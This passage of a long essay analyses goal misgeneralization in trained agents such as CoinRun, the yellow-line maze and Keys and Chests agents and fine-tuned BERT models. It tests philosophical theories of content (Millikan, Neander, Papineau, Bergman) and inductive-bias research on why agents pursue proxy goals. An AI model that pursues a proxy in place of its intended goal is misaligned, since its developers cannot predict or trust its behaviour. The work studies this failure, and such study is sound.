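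However, this way of fixing content can assign different goals to identical agents. A second program could award 10 points and end the level when the agent reaches the spot next to the wall, whether or not a coin is there. On the original training levels, the two programs would award the same points at the same moments, so agents trained with them from the same random seed would end up with identical weights and behave identically in every new level. A theorist who relies on the program would have to say that one agent wants the coin and the other wants to reach the spot. That may be a correct account of what each was selected for, but it could not help anyone predict a difference in their behavior.

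Moving right is a stronger rival to the coin than the wall is, because in training it took the agent to the coin and so helped to cause the reward. Asking whether the agent wants to touch the coin or to move right means choosing between steps in a chain of causes, as with the antelope's haemoglobin and its richer pasture. Papineau's preference for early effects might even favour moving right.

### The yellow line and the keys

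Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. But the researchers call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems.

Caution is justified because the agent got its reward for reaching an object that was both yellow and line-shaped. Both properties belonged to the rewarded object, unlike the wall, which was only present alongside it. The original program doesn't settle which property mattered either, because the training mazes contained no gems or red lines. Someone would have to add a rule for whether those objects earn a reward, and that rule would not be part of the agent's history.

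The possible goals go beyond "color or shape." Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in simplified versions of the maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each in 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem.

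The network receives its picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow shows up in both the red and the green grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents that had learned to find the line mainly in the green grid went for the green line, and agents that had used the red grid went for the gem. The agents had not learned to care about shape. On a plain black background, they divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. How an agent chose between those lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so other factors also affected that preference.

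Agents given the same reward for the same object thus developed different preferences. A theorist could examine each agent's training in more detail to find out which grid it came to rely on. Neander's later theory would support this approach, because it defines content as the feature that a system was selected for responding to. But the answer would then come from how a particular network developed, and the reward history alone would still not settle the content.

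In Keys and Chests, the agent needed a key to open each chest, so training selected for collecting keys as well as for opening chests. In the same way, natural selection favoured the antelope's gene both for increasing oxygen uptake and for giving access to better pasture. The program gives no points for surplus keys, which shows only that keys are a means to reward. A historical theorist can't dismiss key collecting for that reason, because pumping blood and carrying oxygen are the functions of hearts and haemoglobin, even though they too are means to something else.

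Most of the literature on indeterminacy concerns states that describe the world, whereas a desire's content is something the agent would bring about. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, argues that the usual historical account of desires, the kind Papineau offers, is deeply problematic. Proposals that work well for frogs may therefore need changes before we can use them to work out what a trained agent wants.

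### Combining the candidates or choosing one

One way to avoid choosing between the features is to include every feature that caused the selection. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's state is about small, dark, moving food. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, objects that this content is single but implausible. By the same method, a dragonfly would represent a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito, which no scientist studying dragonflies would say. Avoiding indeterminacy is also not enough to make a theory good, since, as Neander once remarked, a theory on which every mental state meant "today is Tuesday" would avoid it too.

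Agar's approach is also of little use when the features separate. An agent that wants something both yellow and line-shaped won't get what it wants from a yellow gem or a red line, and we can't predict from this description which it will settle for. With keys and chests, the combined content might be keys that open chests. An agent that wanted those should ignore surplus keys, but the trained agent did not.

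Martínez also starts with all the candidates, but looks for the kind of thing that explains why they go together. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious because of what peaches are, so the creature's state is about peaches. In the maze, the yellow color and the line shape went together because the researchers chose that picture for the goal. One could say that the agent wanted the object in the picture, but the test mazes didn't contain that object, so this content again wouldn't predict what the agent did there.

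Carolyn Price argues instead that each trait has one correct function, and she sets out principles for finding it. Berent Enç agrees that historical theories need determinate functions but doubts that her principles are enough to provide them. Unlike a combined content, a unique one can imply a definite choice. For instance, if training gave the yellow-line agents the function of reaching yellow things, they should prefer a yellow gem to a green line. But a function derived only from their shared reward history would be the same for all of them, and they chose differently, so any function we assigned would give the wrong prediction for some.

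Artiga's own solution treats two kinds of candidate separately. Some candidates are causes at different points on the path to the brain state. When a dragonfly sees a mosquito, for example, a pattern of light from the mosquito reaches its eye before certain neurons fire. Artiga chooses between the mosquito and the light by looking at the system that uses the neurons' signal to steer the dragonfly towards its prey. An explanation of how this steering has helped dragonflies has to mention the mosquito but not the light. Other candidates are properties of the same thing, such as being a mosquito, being small, having wings and being nutritious. Among these, Artiga chooses the property that best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito explains the other three, whereas being small explains none of the rest. The dragonfly's state is therefore about a mosquito.

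The method works equally well for bees that collect water to cool their hives. Being water explains why the substance is liquid, evaporates and cools the hive. The method leaves some indeterminacy when the explanations are equally good. Real dragonflies eat many kinds of insect, and being an aphid doesn't explain being a mosquito. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", or roughly "a bug".

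We can try the same method on the trained agents, although Artiga says that beliefs and desires may require changes to the theory. In CoinRun, the method should select the coin over the wall, because we don't need the wall to explain the reward. In the maze, neither being yellow nor being line-shaped explains the other. Artiga's rule for such ties is to include both properties, so the content is again a yellow line, which doesn't predict which gem the agent will pursue. In Keys and Chests, having a key partly explains why a chest opened, but an open chest doesn't explain why the agent had a key. This might favour keys, which the agent did pursue. But the match only weakly supports the method, because Artiga designed it for properties that occur together in one thing, and collecting a key and opening a chest are separate events.

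Artiga also argues that the selected content explains behaviour. For example, a toad snaps at a piece of cardboard because it mistakes the cardboard for a fly. This is a reasonable explanation once we have seen the toad snap. But to predict the snap, we would need to know that the toad can't tell small, dark, moving cardboard from a fly, and we can't infer this from the fact that its state is about flies.

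### Accepting that the content is open

The remaining option is to accept that some states have no single content. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in this for simple cases like the frog. Papineau thinks content is indeterminate in creatures whose minds are not organized into beliefs and desires. If the agents in CoinRun and the mazes lack that organization, as small networks trained on simple games plausibly do, he could decline to say exactly what they want.

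Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, develops this position by comparing indeterminate content with vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but "bald" is still a useful word and clearly doesn't apply to a man with a full head of hair. The content of the frog's state is similarly indeterminate within limits. It may be about flies, food or small, dark, moving things, but it isn't about distant helicopters, because responding to helicopters played no part in the success of the frog's ancestors.

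Bergman thinks the long disagreement over which content a good theory should give the frog is evidence for this view, since it may mean that no single content is correct. Philosophers also want content both to make sense of what an animal does, which favours food or flies, and to reflect what the animal can tell apart, which favours small, dark, moving things. Bergman suggests we can say the state has several contents, each with its own use. Knowing that the frog responds to small, dark, moving things helps us predict whether it will snap at a pellet, while knowing whether the thing is food helps us tell whether snapping will do the frog any good.

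Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, uses "indeterminacy profile" for the set of contents a state could have. Bergman had come to think that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, but still defended theories that give some states more than one content. Such a theory has to leave room for error, make sense of behaviour and connect a state with the conditions it carries information about. Bergman argues that a theory can do this without choosing one content for every state.

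For an agent that chooses between a yellow gem and a red line, a profile might include yellow things, lines and yellow lines. Including all three is more accurate than picking one, but the profile gives no probabilities. It is compatible with an agent that always chooses the gem, one that always chooses the line, and one with no preference. Bergman's 2021 paper also sets desires aside, so applying it to goals is an extension.

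Learning can narrow the range of possible contents. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore small, dark things when it has just heard the pop of a pellet gun. If the frog's state were about small, dark, moving things, the frog would now be failing to register something that was there, which is odd because the learning was an improvement. Bergman concludes that the state was about flies, or about edible things, from the start. Schulte suggested to Bergman that the content instead changed when the frog learned. Schulte's interpretation seems safer for predicting behaviour. If a CoinRun agent learns to go for the coin after its developers start moving the coin around, this doesn't show that the earlier agent would have gone for it.

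Fodor's objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. It fails when only one of two features that accompanied the reward helped to trigger it, as with the coin and the wall, but it holds when both features belonged to the object the agent had to reach, as with the yellow line. With keys and chests, both steps helped to earn the reward, so the content is open for Neander's reason rather than Fodor's. Bergman's position seems the most defensible for the yellow line and for keys and chests, but a theorist who adopts it can only list things the agent might pursue.

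The kind of case developers face depends partly on how they train the network. A robot controller that learns by imitation has no reward program to distinguish the butter from its usual place. A historical theorist could point out that the demonstrator's movements went there because the demonstrator was reaching for the butter. The content would then depend on the demonstrator's reasons, which affected the controller only through movements that fit both goals.

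## When the history does single out one feature, does the agent pursue it?

In CoinRun, the causal history favours the coin over the wall, because only the coin triggered the reward. But when researchers moved the coin, the agents didn't pursue it. A theory can therefore survive Fodor's argument and assign a single content, yet still lead us to the wrong prediction about what the agent will do. The philosopher Paul Pietroski described a similar case in 1992, using imaginary creatures called kimu.

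The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the story of the kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu on the hill survive more often, and the mechanism spreads for that reason alone.

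Pietroski thinks B is about red. On a benefit-based theory such as Millikan's, however, a state's content is the condition that made the state useful. Red things were no use to the kimu in themselves, and acting on B helped only when it took the kimu away from snorf. Millikan's theory therefore implies that B means something like "fewer snorf this way" and that nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

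Pietroski proposed a behavioural test. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join the crowd. They may never have seen a snorf and may be unable to recognize one in front of them. Anyone predicting their behaviour from the content Millikan's theory assigns to their mental states would expect them to stay away.

### Why say that the state is about predators?

Millikan accepts that B is about snorf. To find a state's content, she asks which system uses the state and what had to be true on the past occasions when using it helped. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. In the past, diving helped them when there was danger, so the splash means danger.

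A signal can be about something even if it is unreliable. Papineau illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which have a separate alarm call for eagles. Clouds and aeroplanes might set off most of these calls. Calling too often would still be better than calling too rarely, because a false alarm only makes a monkey look up, while a missed eagle can kill it. On a benefit-based theory, the call is about eagles, because looking up helped only when there was an eagle. If the call were instead about whatever usually causes it, it would be about clouds and aeroplanes.

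Millikan also argues that a sign's causes cannot supply its function. As Jacob (2015) explains in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, a function is an effect, whereas what a sign carries information about depends on how the sign came about.

Millikan's reply to Pietroski, published in 2000, separates the properties a state represents from the properties that cause it. She asks how a tortoise could otherwise think "chow this way", since the nutritional value of food is invisible and cannot affect the tortoise's eyes. If the tortoise can represent food without seeing that it is nutritious, the kimu can represent the absence of snorf without being able to detect it.

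Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading because it makes better sense of what the kimu do. Avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red flowers. But wanting to watch a sunrise is a good enough reason to climb a hill, and on Millikan's reading, the kimu have no good reason to run towards snorf with a red flag.

Papineau thinks Pietroski's readers have imagined more than the story contains. If the kimu had general-purpose vision that also helped them avoid blood or find apples, their state might well be about red. But in the story as told, the state only triggers one kind of movement, with one benefit, so it seems natural to say that it is about being clear of predators. Rountree (1997), in *The Plausibility of Teleological Content Ascriptions*, likewise argues that the kimu are too simple to support Pietroski's intuition. Rountree adds that more sophisticated creatures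 of this kind would be unlikely to evolve, and that our intuitions about them would be unreliable.

Neither defence changes where the kimu go. A kimu with special-purpose vision still walks up to the flag. How unlikely the arrangement is to evolve also matters less for trained agents, because developers can easily produce it by accident, for instance by always putting the coin in the same place.

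Defining content by what benefited the agent can also make that content too specific. Eating a fly doesn't benefit a frog if the fly carries a disease or a crow is nearby, which raises the question of whether the frog's state is about uninfected food with no crow around. A similar question arises for CoinRun, where running towards the coin led to reward only if no enemy killed the agent on the way.

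### Content from what a system responds to

In Neander's rival, response-based theory, content is the feature that a system was selected for responding to. She answers Millikan's argument about causes by pointing out that a system can have the function of doing one thing in response to another. Martínez's review of her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental* describes her example of melatonin, a hormone that makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better producing it when the light dims than at random, so selection can favour a mechanism that produces it in response to dimming light.

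Neander's basic condition is that a perceptual state R has the content "there's C" if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to things that are C, because they are C. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that some ancestors had. No kimu's mechanism ever responded to the absence of snorf, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing that and instead favoured it for responding to red. The response was useful because red was usually far from snorf, but that fact isn't part of the content.

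On this theory, the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious. The frog can still make mistakes. When a part of its brain called the thalamus is damaged, it will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

The same condition excludes some stranger candidates. Suppose we call a thing "grue" if it is green and has been observed before 2040, or else if it is blue. Every green thing that helped shape our visual system was also grue. But a system that responded to grue as such would have to change its responses in 2040, which it could not do without a way to track the date.

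Neander needs a second condition because causes come in chains. A cow reflects a pattern of light into the eye, and signals from the eye produce R. If selection favoured producing R in response to cows, it also favoured producing R in response to that pattern of light. Neander chooses the more distant cause by asking which response is the means to the other. The visual system responds to cows by responding to light, but not the reverse, so R is about cows.

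Martínez doubts that causes are definite enough for this purpose. In some contexts, it is perfectly reasonable to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look, which would make its state about bugs after all. If we go instead by what the toad's neurons can discriminate, we are pushed towards nearer causes. In a chain that runs from a bug's appearance X, through the light at the eye Y, to the brain state R, a theorem of information theory guarantees that

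I(Y; R) ≥ I(X; R),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The brain state therefore carries at least as much information about the light as about the bug.

Neander devised her conditions for perception and left thoughts, beliefs and desires outside the theory. The conditions don't carry over easily to desires, because a cow normally causes the perception of a cow, but people mostly want things they don't yet have. Thirst, for example, comes from a lack of water, not from water acting on the senses.

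We could adapt the theory to say that an agent wants a feature if training selected the agent for steering towards it and the feature itself affected the agent's moves. This goes beyond Neander's own proposal. It works well for an agent that steers towards a wall, because the agent is responding to the wall. It works less well for an agent that moves right, which may not be responding to anything on the right, since it could go right by default unless an obstacle made it do something else.

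### The two theories in CoinRun

The table applies both approaches to the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with the coin always at the right-hand end. The response-based theory has two rows because its answer depends on what the network had become sensitive to.

| Theory | Content assigned | Behaviour predicted | Behaviour seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-based | Getting the coin | Goes to the coin wherever it is | Often ran past the coin |
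| Response-based, if the moves depended on the end wall | Reaching the wall | Runs past the coin and stops at the wall | Ran past the coin, and passed through the wall whenever the researchers made it permeable |
| Response-based, if the moves depended only on obstacles along the way | Moving right | Runs past the coin, and through the wall if possible | Did so |

The benefit-based row assumes the content is the coin, because running right earned reward by reaching the coin. Papineau's rule, which prefers early effects, might instead select moving right, which would fit the behaviour. But applying the rule properly requires dividing the network into components and finding out what each one does, and the reward history doesn't contain that information.

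The last row fits best, but we can choose it over the row above only because of what happened at the permeable wall. Before that test, no one could have chosen between them from the reward program and the training levels alone.

### Does the agent want the coin but expect it elsewhere?

Desires lead to action only when combined with beliefs, so a benefit-based theorist can say that the CoinRun agent wants the coin but wrongly believes it is at the right-hand end of the level.

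If the agent wants the coin, Papineau's theory also identifies what it believes. Running right will satisfy the desire only if the coin is on the right, so the state that causes the running is a belief that the coin is there. Like the belief behind a trip to the fridge, it is about where the wanted thing is, and it becomes false when the researchers move the coin.

But we could come up with such a belief for almost any behaviour. If the agent had stood still, we could have said it believed the coin would come to it. The defence needs evidence about the agent's beliefs other than the run it is supposed to explain.

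Millikan would have a further difficulty. To exclude gravity and oxygen from what the frog's state represents, she allows only conditions that vary with that state. This rule would also exclude the coin's position at the right-hand end of the level, because the coin was always there in CoinRun's training levels. The coin's distance from the agent did vary, but a belief about distance would not explain why the agent ran past a coin it had already reached.

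Tests with the coin in plain view count against the defence. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent to compare with their own method. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent. An agent that wanted the coin and had merely expected it at the wall should have turned back when it saw the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

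*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a more general test. To find out whether an agent intended to get the coin, we guarantee that it will get the coin and see whether it changes its behaviour. The standard CoinRun agent carries on as before, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places does change its behaviour. It no longer travels to the end of the level if the coin is directly in front of it, so the paper concludes that it did intend to get the coin.

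An agent might also carry on past the coin because it doesn't register it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position might not recognize it elsewhere. It would then be like a kimu that can't recognize a snorf. We can easily see the coin, but the network may not distinguish it from the scenery.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and tested it in 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever the agent's choice of move became unusually uncertain, a second agent, trained on levels of the new kind, chose the move instead. This happened most often at the far right wall and rarely when the first agent met the coin in the middle of a level.

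Trinh and colleagues mention the possibility that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. This would support the mistaken-belief defence. But training levels ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little practice choosing moves there. Its uncertainty could come from this unfamiliarity, without any expectation about coins.

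The researchers then trained two programs to decide when the second agent should take over. One program received the picture of the level. It handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal encoding of the picture, taken from the layer just before that agent's output. It handed over control 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin.

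This makes it a serious possibility that the agent failed to perceive the coin, though that conclusion may be too strong. The layer just before the output may contain mainly what matters for choosing a move, so earlier layers could have represented the coin and later ones dropped it. Langosco and colleagues also measured a slight influence of the coin, which suggests that some information about it reached the output.

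If the network never registered the coin, Neander's theory implies that the network does not represent the coin, because training cannot have selected a sensitivity the network lacked. A benefit-based theorist could still say that the agent wants the coin but cannot see it, as Millikan says of the tortoise and the nutritional value of its food, although this desire would never help the agent find a coin that had moved.

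Poor perception is a less plausible explanation in Keys and Chests. The agent opened chests during training, so it could evidently respond to both kinds of object, yet it collected surplus keys before opening the last chest. A defender would have to say that the agent wanted open chests and believed every key would open another one. It could have believed this, since every key had been worth having in training. But the agent also pursued keys already in its inventory, which would require another false belief, and the behaviour would again be the only evidence for it.

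### Reward history or sensitivity

Developers can often work out benefit-based content from the reward program and the training levels, without studying the network. But agents that behave differently can then get the same content. In training, some agents always found the coin on the right and others found it in many places, but getting it earned the reward for both. A benefit-based theorist would say that both kinds of agent want the coin, even though only the second kind reliably goes for it when it is moved.

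Response-based content can differ between these agents, so it gives better predictions. But we have to know what each network was sensitive to, and we can't learn that from its reward history, as we saw from the yellow-line agents' different colour preferences.

We could find out what a network is sensitive to by testing it. We offer a toad a small, dark, moving piece of cardboard and learn that the toad cannot tell it from a fly. Langosco and colleagues let the actor pass through the wall and learned that it hadn't been heading for the wall. Each test is itself one of the unfamiliar situations whose outcome we wanted to predict. The results may still help us predict what the agent will do in similar situations, but those predictions would rest on its past behavior and would need no theory of content.

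Some unfamiliar situations may also put an agent into states that training never produced. Neander extends her theory to states that played no part in selection by treating them as part of an ordered system, like the marks on a dial, which stand for values in order. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, object that this doesn't settle what those states represent. They imagine a system with five states for different accelerations, two of which never occurred during selection. The ordering places the two missing values between the others, but because Neander allows the spacing to be distorted, several assignments of values fit the history equally well.

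Historical theorists who take content from the benefit can determine it from the reward history, but it may not predict what the agent does. Taking content from the response gives better predictions, but requires knowing more about the network than its reward history contains.

A benefit-based theorist can reply that a standard of success is meant to allow for unsatisfied desires. On this view, the agent fails when it runs past the coin, just as a monkey fails when it gives an eagle call and there is only a cloud. Papineau adds that failure doesn't require damage. He criticizes Neander for assuming that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction just because the environment is unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a speck of mud. The CoinRun agent was undamaged when the researchers moved the coin, but on Papineau's view we can still say that it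 went wrong.

This is a fair defence of benefit-based content as a standard, but to predict where the agent will go, developers still have to find out what it responds to.

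## Do inductive biases settle which feature the agent pursues?

Developers can't tell from the reward history which features a network responds to, but they might be able to work this out from its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues argued that misgeneralization depends mostly on whether the biases of the network and the training algorithm favour a proxy goal.

### Odds that training leaves alone

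Suppose that, before training, a certain kind of network is nine times as likely to become an agent that seeks yellow things as one that seeks lines. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells us how training should change these odds:

odds after = odds before × P(training data | seeks yellow) / P(training data | seeks lines).

If every training maze contains one yellow line and nothing else worth reaching, both kinds of agent succeed every time. The fraction equals 1, so odds of 9 to 1 stay at 9 to 1 however many mazes the agent trains on.

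One maze with a yellow gem, a red line and a reward only for the line would change this, because an agent that seeks yellow would fail there. If we required perfect performance, that maze would rule out yellow-seeking. But training usually stops a little short of perfection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent with the wrong goal can still be nearly optimal if such mazes are rare enough, so the odds from before training may still matter.

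The calculation treats the two goals as mutually exclusive. An agent that seeks both yellow things and lines would be a third possibility, with its own probability.

### Simple functions come up more often

To use the formula, we need to know where the 9 to 1 comes from. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured odds of this kind in small networks. Each network received seven bits, ones or zeros, and answered yes or no. There are 128 possible inputs, and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from inputs to answers. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time.

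Some functions came up far more often than others. The probability P(f) of getting a function f stayed roughly within the bound

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

K(f) is the complexity of the function f, roughly the length in bits of its shortest description. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the researchers estimated it from how far a compression method could shorten the list of 128 answers. The constants a and b don't depend on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. Two functions that are both as probable as the bound allows would then have to differ by just over three bits to give odds of 9 to 1. The bound sets only a maximum, so a simple function can still be improbable.

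The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no mistakes on them. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit those 64 answers perfectly, and they differ only on the other 64 inputs. Since they all fit equally well, their probabilities after training are proportional to P(f) under Bayes' rule. Gradient descent doesn't explicitly follow Bayes' rule, but the complexities of the functions it found were close to what the calculation predicted.

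Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. With the same architecture and data, the networks then did much worse at learning simple functions. This is good evidence that the bias affects how a network generalizes.

It's much harder to use the bias to predict what one network will do. Networks trained on the same data from 1,000 random starts learned many different functions. The theory predicted how complex these functions would tend to be, but not which answer a particular network would give to a particular input. The experiments also concerned classification, and the calculation doesn't account for how an agent's early choices in reinforcement learning affect what it encounters later.

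We also need to know which goal is simpler for the network. A network doesn't encode its goals in English, so "go right" may not be simpler for it than "find the coin", even though the phrase sounds simpler. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that complexity depends on the description language, and that someone could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. To predict that a network will prefer the simpler goal, we need to choose a measure of simplicity that suits the network before we see what it does.

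### Features that are easy to extract

A more practical approach is to measure how easily a network can detect each feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They created artificial data with two features and made one more available by amplifying its contribution to the input.

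When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If it was available enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. The effect was weak in purely linear networks, appeared with a single layer of nonlinear units and grew with more layers. In images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the answer, a standard image classifier relied more on the colour of a larger circle, even when the square's colour predicted the answer better.

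Repeating a feature in the input is one way to amplify it. This may explain why the agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' dish game were more robust once the researchers stopped repeating the dish's position.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which feature a network would rely on, using a measurement made before it trained on the task. For each feature, they trained a network to detect that feature alone and calculated how many bits are needed to communicate the correct answers with the network's help. The faster the network learns to detect the feature, the fewer bits are needed. The intended feature's relative extractability is the number of bits for the unwanted feature divided by the number for the intended one.

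In one experiment, a small network classified lists of ten numbers, and the unwanted feature was the presence of a 2. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the network learned to use it even though only 0.1% of the training lists separated the two features. When the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which was about a thousand times harder to extract, the network still made mistakes even when a large share of the lists separated the features.

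The researchers then tested language models on 20 pairs of features in English sentences, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject and whether the sentence began with a certain word. The more extractable the intended feature was, the fewer separating examples the models needed. The rank correlation between the two, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the intended feature was the more extractable of the pair, models used it even if the two features coincided in every training example.

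In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues found the same tendency in models that learn from reward. They rewarded GPT-2, an early language model, for writing positive text if the prompt had a certain feature and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the word "review" always accompanied a high rating. Across a range of tasks, when the two features always coincided during training, the models earned more reward on prompts that separated them if the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. In the rating task, 5% of training prompts had to contain "review" without a high rating before the model learned to ignore the word. In a harder task, the figure was 50%.

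So extractability helps predict which of two co-rewarded features a network will use. But Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which training had plainly failed, and considered only one unwanted feature at a time. Lovering and colleagues note that they hadn't shown that extractability causes a network to use a feature. We also can't always measure extractability independently of the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut predicted the right answer more reliably. When there were several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later.

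### Colour, shape and the random seed

These findings may explain why the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. The network receives colour directly as numbers, but it has to learn to recognize a shape from the arrangement of many pixels. A developer who knew this might have predicted that the agents would follow colour.

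Ramanauskas and Şimşek found problems with both the evidence and the explanation. The game shrinks its image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. So in many trials, the agent may have gone for the gem because it couldn't see the line. A single percentage also doesn't measure how much agents differ, although Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds.

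Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and put them in small mazes without dead ends. This cut the computing time needed to train an agent from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000. The trained agents reached an object in about four steps on average, compared with 96 for random moves. Since an agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident, they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

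The rule "colour over shape" predicted the choice between the yellow gem and a red line fairly well, since most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, though several equally competent agents had no preference. The rule did badly when the line was green, because many of the agents then preferred the line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the difference to whether an agent had learned to find the yellow line in the red grid of its input or the green one. The mazes' textured backgrounds contained unequal amounts of red and green, which probably made one grid more useful than the other. With plain black backgrounds, the red-line and green-line tests gave much more similar results.

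The agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines on black backgrounds, so the odds for the choice of grid were close to 1 to 1. Changing the random seed was enough to change the result. Many agents had no strong preference between the two lines, which suggests that they used both grids. The seed set both the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained in, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

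Even knowing the grid would not be enough, because an agent's choice between those lines only partly predicted how often it preferred the yellow gem to the red line (R² = 0.56). One agent trained on yellow lines preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

Another experiment gave more direct evidence against the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appeared in only one grid. They expected no misgeneralization, since the agents had no choice of grid. But when they offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. They could not explain this result.

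They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. One agent had no colour preference and was competent in every test. Another strongly favoured purple lines and did worse than random moves when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If the true rate of such agents is one in 512, a developer who trained 100 agents would have about an 82% chance of never seeing one.

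### One hundred copies of BERT

Language models also vary from run to run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (trained further) 100 copies of the same trained BERT model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small added layer that gave the answer.

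The 100 models got between 83.6% and 84.8% right on new examples of the kind used in training. But the training data also favoured the shortcut of answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. Lovering and colleagues report that the shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples with such overlap. McCoy and colleagues tested the models on sentence pairs for which the shortcut always gives the wrong answer and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

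| Kind of sentence | Example of a wrong inference | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer, so the lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists, so the artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge, so the athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
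| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor, so the student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All 100 models failed on passives, so we could predict how any one of them would behave on those sentences. For the swapped sentences, we could give only a range and an average, even though the model, data and training method were the same.

McCoy and colleagues think the variation arises because many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so small chance differences determine which one training reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study that divided the 100 models into those that used grammar fairly well and those that relied on the words alone. The two groups lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

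How much runs differ may also depend on how hard a rule is to learn. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) reports experiments with parity rules, which depend on whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. With groups of four, runs with different random seeds learned the rule at nearly the same point in training. With groups of six, one kind of network learned it in only one of three runs, even with 65,536 training examples.

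### A rule or a list of tokens

Developers can sometimes change which solution a network learns without separating the two features. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks to complete patterns made of arbitrary tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. After "x y x, p q", the next token should be p, because the first pattern ends by repeating its first token. After "x y y, p q", it should be q.

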